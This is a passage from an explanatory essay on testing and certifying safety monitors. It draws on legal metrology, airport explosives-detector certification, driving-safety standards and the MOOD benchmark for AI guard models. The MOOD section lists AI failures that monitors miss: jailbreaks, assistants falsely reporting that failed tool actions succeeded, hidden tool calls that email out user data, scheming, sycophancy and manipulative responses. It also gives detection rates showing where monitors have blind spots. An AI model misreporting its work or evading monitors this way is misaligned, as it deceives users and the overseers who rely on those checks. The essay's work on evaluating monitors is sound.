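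Inspectors also have to check that an instrument in use matches the approved prototype. They usually compare version numbers and a hash, a short code calculated from the program file. If a single bit of the file changes, so does the hash. In *Risk-Based Continuous Quality Control for Software in Legal Metrology* (2023), Esche, Ho and colleagues pointed out that even recompiling an unchanged program can alter the hash, because the compiler may insert the time. They propose comparing behaviour instead. An algorithm sends the instrument many sequences of inputs, records the outputs and works out a model of its internal states. Inspectors can then compare this model with the prototype's, and a risk assessment identifies the differences that should lead to a new certificate.

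Testing every possible input suits a taximeter, which has a limited number of states and buttons. It wouldn't work for a detector that reads images, because even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image has 256^10,000 possible versions. Inspectors could still use a hash to verify a network whose weights are fixed. If the weights change, they could run a stored set of test images through the old and new versions and compare the alarms. This comparison would only cover conditions similar to those in the images.

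Hardly anyone has tried these rules on real products. In *Conformity assessment of measuring instruments with artificial intelligence* (2021), Esche, Meyer and Nischwitz cited industry feedback that AI would soon become more common in legal metrology. Four years later, Thiel still described such applications as infrequent.

Thiel also discusses how a learned instrument could cheat very efficiently by exploiting the legal error limits. Suppose the law allows a meter to be wrong by up to 2% in either direction. A network trained to maximise the seller's revenue would over-read by just under 2% and pass every accuracy test, while each customer paid almost 2% too much. European law prohibits this, and Thiel expects assessors to detect it before approval. But if the meter keeps learning after approval, the bias could develop then, so inspectors would also need to look for it in service.

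### Preparing for the test

Any test with a pass mark gives manufacturers a reason to train their products for it. The EN 54 standards specify the fuels, quantities and tray sizes for the test fires. A manufacturer could film hundreds of heptane fires in trays of that size, train a video detector on them and pass, even if the detector would miss a burning sofa. An older infrared detector has only a few adjustable settings, so a manufacturer has less scope to tailor it to the test.

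Secret test items make such training harder, and they also keep attackers from learning which items the detector doesn't have to find. ECAC's secrecy is incomplete, since makers can apply for access to the requirements and hear their detection rates for each coded threat. They can also come back with a new version. Suppose the pass mark is 90 out of 100 hidden items, and a detector finds 85% of such items on average. It has about a 10% chance of passing. If the maker submits five versions that are no better, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

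1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

A laboratory can limit this by using new items for each attempt or by counting earlier failures against the maker. The cost of testing and the long wait also discourage repeated attempts.

It is difficult to be fair to makers without revealing too much about the test. In 1993, the National Research Council published a protocol for testing explosive detectors for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It lets makers see the test bags in advance so that they can set their thresholds. They don't learn how often or where the testers will hide explosives, and they can't change any settings once the test has begun. This is reasonable for a detector with one threshold, but the maker of a learned detector could train it on the test bags and reduce its false alarms on those bags specifically. To prevent this, the testers would need to provide different bags from the same sources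 for preparation, just as developers keep their validation and test data separate.

The main argument for accepting these difficulties is independence. Developers who test their own monitors can let the test data influence the design, as happened with the Gemini probes and Claude Code's auto mode, so a buyer would prefer a test run by someone else. ECAC rotates its tests among the centres to keep them impartial, and the American protocol adds an independent observer who comments on possible bias.

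A common test also makes products comparable. If each maker in BRE's hangar had chosen its own fires, all three might have reported alarm rates above 90%, and nobody would have seen the gap between 92% and 21%. Buyers can't use BRE's result to choose between the systems because BRE agreed not to name them, whereas an official list names the products that passed.

### Retesting and checks in service

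Limiting an approval to the tested configuration protects buyers from untested changes, but it also delays improvements. ECAC reduces the work by matching the test to the change. New detection hardware needs a full test. If only the detection software has changed, the laboratory can run the new software on raw data stored from an earlier full test of identical hardware. For a change that doesn't affect detection, such as a new battery, reviewing documents may be enough.

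The test on stored data is a replay, which suits baggage better than cars or agents because a suitcase doesn't react to an alarm. ECAC warns that missing or corrupted data can affect the result. A replay also presents the same items in the same bags each time, so every result the maker learns helps it adapt the next version to that collection.

ECAC's own fees are modest (€4,880 for a full test and €3,253 for a replay in 2025), although the test centre charges separately. Time is the greater obstacle, because the management group usually assigns tests at its meetings in March, June and October, and reporting after a test can take more than two months. A maker that retrains its network every month therefore can't deliver most of its versions to airports. For a probe, the tested configuration would also have to include the monitored language model, so every update to that model would require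 a re-test even if the probe hadn't changed.

Conditions of use keep changing while a design waits for approval. ECAC's results don't expire unless the standard becomes obsolete. Its July 2026 list of explosives detectors (ECAC, 2026) still includes a scanner and algorithm with a result from September 2017. ECAC has since recorded a change to that entry, apparently because the tray's maker has a new name. The test doesn't have to be repeated even though people pack differently than they did in 2017.

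The National Research Council's protocol notes that bags vary with the season and the destination, and that tourists pack differently from business travellers. It also describes a practical obstacle to testing under real conditions. Testers can use real explosives at a dedicated site, but they usually have to pack the bags themselves. If they test at an airport to use passengers' bags, they usually have to replace the explosives with harmless imitations. Each site therefore gives a realistic measurement of only one error rate: missed explosives at the dedicated site, and false alarms at the airport.

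The protocol therefore separates certification, a pass-or-fail test on a standard set of bags, from tests that measure performance at a particular airport. Five years later, the National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) recommended checks on machines already in service. At every change of shift, staff would scan a standard object containing imitation explosives surrounded by materials such as clothes, food and plastic. From time to time, testers would also run a smaller set of bags through the machine and compare the results with those the FAA had obtained for the same bags on the certified machine.

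The full certification set had about 2,150 bags, and the report's example of a portable set has 430. If a machine flags 20% of harmless bags, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 1.7 percentage points with 2,150 harmless bags and 3.8 with 430. A machine whose false-alarm rate had risen from 20% to 22% would probably pass the smaller test. At an airport that screens 50,000 bags a day, that rise would mean 1,000 more searches a day.

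The report also recommends checking how many of the bags both machines classify correctly. This is particularly useful for a learned detector with fixed weights. If the certified machine and the one at the airport run the same network but classify the same bag differently, their images must differ, perhaps because the bag's contents have moved or an X-ray source is wearing out.

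## Conditions nobody foresaw

A developer who says she has tested a monitor in all conditions could mean that she tested every condition on her list, that she tested every combination of those conditions, or that the list contains everything the monitor will encounter. With enough time, she can test every listed condition and every combination, but she can't make sure the list is complete, because she can't plan a test for a condition she hasn't thought of.

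Test coverage is the share of the conditions of use that the tests have exercised. A developer doesn't know the total number of conditions in the real world, so she can calculate coverage only for the conditions on her own list.

### Conditions and combinations

Suppose the list for a car's monitor has ten factors, such as rain, darkness and road surface, and each factor has five values. Five tests are enough to try every value once, because each test sets all ten factors. Trying every combination takes 5^10 = 9,765,625 tests, which would take a simulator more than 18 years at one minute per test.

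Pairwise testing is a compromise in which every two values of different factors occur together in at least one test. Haq and colleagues chose their 90 driving scenarios this way. With ten factors of five values each, there are 45 pairs of factors and 25 combinations of values per pair, or 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, and a well-chosen set of 50 tests covers them all.

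The method assumes that one or two particular values, such as heavy rain and darkness, are enough to cause most failures. It can miss a failure that occurs only when heavy rain, darkness and a dirty lens coincide. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and each test contains 120 of them, so 50 tests cover at most 6,000, or 40%. Even if the tests include the dangerous combination, they may run it only once, and a monitor that misses half the pedestrians in those conditions would pass that run half the time.

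Fifty pairwise tests also can't give the miss rate in use, because they include rare combinations about as often as common ones.

### Whether the list is complete

NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024) to help the US aviation regulator certify aircraft with learned components. They count a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed for. This completeness is only "internal", because it assumes that someone has already identified all the relevant characteristics of those conditions. If the list of characteristics for a runway detector omits fresh paint on the runway, a dataset without fresh paint can still count as complete.

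Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, propose rules for networks that detect other aircraft in camera images. Under these rules, the applicant should list every external condition the network may encounter, along with the expected proportions. They also expect developers to add requirements as they come across further situations, which suggests that the first list won't be complete. Ferreira and colleagues go further, calling it impossible to validate the whole operational design domain because images can vary in so many ways.

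Developers can still improve the list of conditions. Agogino and colleagues suggest using hazard analysis to construct scenarios, then varying the conditions and events in them. They also warn that tests can be biased if the testers aren't independent of the developers. Gariel and colleagues would prefer that an independent party collect the data for the final test, or at least that the data come from separate flights. An outsider may think of conditions the developers overlooked, although both could overlook the same ones.

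### Neuron coverage

Another approach avoids the list by counting parts of the network instead of conditions in the world. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed this measure, called neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). A test covers a neuron if it raises the neuron's output above a chosen level, and

neuron coverage = neurons covered by at least one test / all neurons.

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, is adapted from software testing, where engineers check that their tests have run every line of code. Low coverage is a clear warning there, because a line that never ran could contain any mistake. High coverage is weaker evidence for a network than for code, because the network's answer depends on how strongly many neurons respond together. If 1,000 neurons can each be on or off, they have 2^1,000 possible patterns, but two tests could cover every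 neuron if each turned on a different half.

Useless tests can also increase neuron coverage. An image of random noise may activate neurons that no street scene does, but the developer learns nothing from it about performance on streets. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test images designed to increase neuron coverage. They found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards certain answers.

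Agogino and colleagues prefer to extract rules that describe when a network gives a certain output, then count how many a test set exercises. These rules have a clearer meaning than individual neurons. But they describe only what the network has learned, so if it never learned to recognise wheelchairs, there is no rule about wheelchairs to test.

### Known and unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, explicitly addresses unknown conditions. It covers dangerous behaviour that occurs when nothing is broken, for example because a camera system can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Under the standard, developers classify each driving scenario as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which discusses an earlier version, describes the treatment of unknown hazardous scenarios as the standard's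 most original feature.

Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly and change the system to make dangerous behaviour less likely. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they have to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. They can drive under ordinary conditions and count the dangerous events, whatever the cause, and a long enough road test can include conditions that nobody foresaw.

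The developers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, then derive a target for the road test from them. If they accept one dangerous event per million kilometres, they need to drive about three million kilometres without one to be 95% confident that they have met the criterion.

A car that failed to detect any wheelchair user might still meet the criterion, because the criterion is an average and the car would rarely encounter one. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) reports that the standard therefore also requires that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. This requirement protects wheelchair users only if someone has already identified the scenario that endangers them. The paper also criticises how the standard specifies its acceptance criteria, on which the length of the road test depends.

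*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The review describes the goal as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios and argues that having fewer of them lowers the risk. But the number of scenarios is a poor measure of risk, because some are far more frequent or harmful than others. Suppose developers eliminate 100 scenarios that each cause one crash per ten billion kilometres. Together, these caused one crash per 100 million kilometres. If one remaining scenario causes a crash every ten million kilometres, it causes ten times as many crashes as those 100 combined.

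The estimate can also be wrong or become outdated. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the standard requires developers to monitor vehicles after release, which can include checking whether the risk estimate was accurate.

### Tests without a miss

The three-million-kilometre figure comes from a calculation that also applies to a monitor's miss rate. If a monitor misses a share p of dangerous cases, its chance of catching all of n independent ones is

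(1 − p)^n.

A monitor that misses 0.1% of cases has just under a 5% chance of catching all 3,000 cases in a test. A developer whose monitor catches all 3,000 can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 0.1%. In general, n cases without a miss give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence. If the monitor misses one case, the developer needs about 4,740 cases for the same 0.1% limit.

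As with the false-alarm limits discussed earlier, this holds only for independent cases from the tested distribution.

Suppose a share u of the dangerous cases in use occur in conditions that the tests didn't include. The monitor might miss all of them, so the developer can only say that

overall miss rate ≤ (1 − u)p + u.

With u at 1%, more tests of the same kind soon stop helping:

| Cases tested without a miss | Limit in tested conditions | Overall limit |
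|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.00% |

The overall limit can't fall below 1%, no matter how many cases she adds from the conditions she has already tested. If she instead identified half of the untested cases and tested 3,000 of them without a miss, the limit would fall to about 0.6%.

Assuming the monitor misses every untested case is pessimistic but not absurd, since the simplest Gemini probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The share u is also easy to underestimate, because it is a share of dangerous cases, not of all use. If 1% of driving happens in untested conditions and dangerous cases are ten times as common there as elsewhere, u is about 9%.

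### The chance that the next condition is new

A developer can't count the conditions she has never encountered, but she can estimate how often they will occur. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. She collects N observations from use, sorts them into kinds, and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are f₁ of these, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

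f₁/N.

We can see why this works by setting aside one observation and checking whether its kind occurs among the rest. If that kind was observed only once, the observation looks new. Doing this for each of the N observations in turn would give f₁ that look new.

Suppose a fleet of cars records 2,000 dangerous situations of 130 kinds, and 20 of those kinds occur once. The estimate is 20/2,000, or 1%. A common approximation for the 95% margin of error also uses f₂, the number of kinds that occur exactly twice:

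1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂)/N.

If f₂ is 15, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, so the true chance is probably between 0.3% and 1.7%. If the developer has tested her monitor on all 130 kinds, she can use this estimate for u in the calculation above.

The estimate assumes that she sampled the observations the way future use will produce them. A fleet that records only in summer gives no information about snow, and the estimate would be just as low if the cars were about to drive through their first winter. The observations also need to be independent. If one car passes the same roadworks 50 times, those recordings add to N but almost certainly not to f₁, which makes new conditions look rarer than they are.

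The result also depends on how she defines a kind. If she sorts every situation under "rain" or "no rain", no kind will have just one observation, so the estimate will be zero. If she describes each situation in full detail, every one will be its own kind, so the estimate will be 100%. She needs kinds within which the monitor performs about equally well, and she may not know what those are.

When a language model's monitor blocks the known jailbreaks, attackers have a reason to invent new ones. Estimates based on past attacks will therefore probably understate how often new kinds will appear.

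### Withholding whole kinds of failure

To simulate unforeseen failures, researchers can withhold a whole kind of failure from training, much as they withhold a dataset of prompts. This is hard with existing guard models because companies train them on vast safety datasets, so outsiders can't tell which failures are new to the model.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a deliberately restricted training set of 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from a public collection, and a language model wrote the responses with varying degrees of harmful intent.

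Seven kinds of failure appear only in the test sets, which contain between 583 and 2,203 conversations each:

- jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in a simple code
- false claims about tools, as when an assistant reports that a failed action succeeded
- hidden tool calls, such as secretly emailing a user's data to someone
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a malicious plan
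- extreme sycophancy, or flattering users instead of telling them the truth
- controlling responses, which subtly push users towards harmful behaviour.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the guard model's training conversations for these failures. For most types of failure, it found matches in less than 1% of the conversations, but for controlling responses it found them in 7.8%. The researchers attribute the matches mostly to mistakes by the language model.

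They then tested four ways to detect unfamiliar conversations. One trains five guard models and uses the highest score, in the hope that at least one model will score an unfamiliar conversation highly. Another measures perplexity, which is high when a model trained on safe conversations predicts the words poorly. A third asks a language model, trained only to follow instructions, how certain it is about whether a conversation is acceptable.

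The remaining method, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a conversation's activations are from those of safe training conversations. If x is the list of activations, μ their average on the safe conversations and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The covariance matrix describes how the activations vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to a step in a direction where safe conversations hardly vary than to an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot.

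To combine a detector with the guard model, Feng and colleagues added the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the seven test sets didn't influence the choice. They set each monitor's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

### What the detectors added

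The main results are for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised the average detection rate, or recall, from 38.8% to 45.7%. The abstract reports an increase from 39% to 45%, consistent with another table that lists 44.8% for the same combination.

These averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which both monitors caught about 91%. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%:

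| Unfamiliar failure | Guard model | With both detectors | Guard model trained on the other six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
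| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

The detectors helped a lot with jailbreaks but hardly at all with insecure code or deception about tools. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few strange words in a tool call barely change it. Mahalanobis distance fails if the guard model's activations for an unfamiliar conversation resemble those for familiar ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training data. This is also a reason to distrust neuron coverage, since a new condition may activate the same neurons as an old one.

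The five guard models together did slightly worse than one, averaging 37.1%, because they tended to give similar scores. In one comparison, model size mattered less than the detectors. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors caught 36.7%, while one with 32 billion parameters and no detector caught 36.0%. But for the largest Gemma model, adding both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The researchers suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

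A developer could get much of the same improvement by lowering the guard model's threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the guard model caught 44.1% without any detector, so adding the two detectors together helped about as much as allowing twice as many false alarms on familiar conversations. Mahalanobis distance alone looked better at the 2% rate, where it raised the average to 56.3%.

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which the guard model was trained on six kinds of failure, so only the seventh was new to it. Its average of 51.8% is higher than the detectors', but some kinds of failure resemble each other. For example, a model trained on false claims about tools has an advantage with hidden tool calls.

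To allow for this, Feng and colleagues also trained guard models on one extra kind each and counted a failure as detected if any of the six relevant models flagged it. These separate models caught 58.4% of scheming failures, compared with 81.6% for the single model trained on all six kinds. For jailbreaks, the separate models caught more (68.6% compared with 61.2%). The comparison favours the separate models somewhat, because six monitors that each have a 1% false-alarm rate can together flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. More varied training data therefore helps with some unfamiliar failures, but developers can't assume it will help with any particular one.

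### False alarms in Swahili

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar safe conversations. Feng and colleagues measured false alarms on unfamiliar ones by translating 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with both detectors added, it flagged 97.8%.

If 2% of a chatbot's harmless traffic were in Swahili and the rest resembled the training data, the overall false-alarm rate would be

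0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 97.8% ≈ 2.9%.

Nearly every Swahili speaker would trigger an alarm, which could make the chatbot useless to them if it blocked flagged conversations.

Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector reduced the false-alarm rate of the detector and guard model combined from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. But developers can do this only after noticing the problem, and they have to repeat it for every new kind of harmless input. The test sets contain no harmful Swahili conversations, so it's also unclear whether the detector would still flag those after the change.

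### Whether withheld failures resemble unforeseen ones

Researchers can withhold a type of failure from a monitor's training only if they already know about it and can collect hundreds of examples. Failures that nobody has imagined may be harder to detect for the same reason that nobody imagined them. An assistant that gives slightly worse advice to certain users might go unnoticed, for example, whereas a strange jailbreak in code is easy to recognise as a separate kind of failure.

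The withheld failures may not be entirely new to the underlying language model either. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some probably appear in the huge collection of text used for its initial training. They argue that a guard model mostly learns what counts as safe in later training, and the low detection rates support this. The detection rate for insecure code was 0.0%, whereas a guard model that had already learned to recognise such code as unsafe would have caught some of it.

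MOOD is therefore good evidence that guard models can fail badly on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence of how often they will. The guard model's detection rate ranged from 0.0% to 82.7% across the seven kinds of problem, so the average depends heavily on which kinds the researchers chose. Nobody knows how to draw a random sample of future failures. Even if the seven kinds were such a sample and a monitor had performed well on all of them, it could still fail on up to 35% of other kinds at the 95% confidence level.

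A closer imitation would be to store a monitor, wait until people discover new failures, and test the old monitor on them, since its developers couldn't have prepared for those failures. Even this test would include only failures that someone noticed, and its results would come too late to inform the decision to deploy that version.

### Restricting use to tested conditions

Developers can respond to this gap by using the system only in conditions they have tested. Agogino and colleagues include limitations of use among the possible requirements for a learned component in an aircraft. If the component can't perform well enough on inputs outside its operational design domain, the surrounding system should filter out those inputs. For example, an aircraft could switch off a camera-based landing system at night or when an instrument reports poor visibility.

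Restricting a system to the conditions its monitor was tested in makes the test results more relevant. If a monitor has passed 3,000 tests in clear daylight and the aircraft uses the system only in clear daylight, fewer dangerous cases fall outside the tested distribution. The filter that enforces the restriction can often be a simple rule about altitude, time of day or prompt length, which engineers can check more easily than another network. A company whose tests cover only short prompts could reject longer ones or send them to a different monitor.

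This restriction makes the system less useful. A landing aid that works only in good weather is unavailable when pilots need it most, and few companies would want a chatbot that accepts only English prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. The restriction also has to apply to the monitored system, because switching off the monitor in fog while the car keeps driving would make the car less safe.

Restricting a system to specified conditions also depends on having listed the relevant ones. Agogino and colleagues give three reasons why a model may receive unfamiliar inputs: someone left a relevant condition out of the specification, the developers sampled a specified condition badly, or the surrounding system failed to filter out an excluded input. A filter addresses only the last. A rule that requires daylight and good visibility won't stop an aircraft from approaching a freshly painted runway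 if nobody listed paint as a factor.

### Adding a detector of unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar input doesn't need a rule for each condition or examples of each attack, so it might notice the fresh paint or a new jailbreak. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues argue for this approach in slides for ICLR, a machine learning conference. They describe the usual practice as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch failures and new ones follow. Their proposed guardrail learns what safe use looks like and treats any deviation as suspicious. They argue that when the meaning of each prompt is represented as numbers, safe prompts cluster in one region and harmful prompts tend to fall outside it.

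A detector can flag an unusual input only if it represents the feature that makes the input unusual. *Position*, a critique of popular detection methods, argues that a classifier trained only on familiar categories can't be expected to identify unfamiliar inputs. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one or the other. This objection applies to detectors that use a classifier's confidence or internal features, including a Mahalanobis detector based on a guard model. Perplexity comes from a model that predicts words, so it avoids this problem, but it still missed nearly all the insecure code.

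Because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, such a detector can also raise many false alarms, as it did on the Swahili conversations.

Suppose that a monitor with a detector catches a share d of the dangerous cases in untested conditions. The limit on its overall miss rate becomes

(1 − u)p + u(1 − d).

If u is 1%, p is 0.1% and d is 39%, the average for MOOD's unfamiliar failures, the limit falls from 1.1% to 0.7%. But a developer has no good way to measure d for conditions that nobody has foreseen, and if she sets it to zero to be safe, the limit returns to 1.1%.

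The two approaches work better together than separately. A simple filter can reliably exclude night flights, and a detector may catch some of the conditions that the filter's designers forgot. The system also needs a safe way to handle the inputs that either one rejects. Agogino and colleagues describe monitors that can switch control from a learned component to a backup that engineers have verified by other means. Without such a backup, a pilot alerted to an unfamiliar runway a few seconds before touchdown may have too little time to respond.
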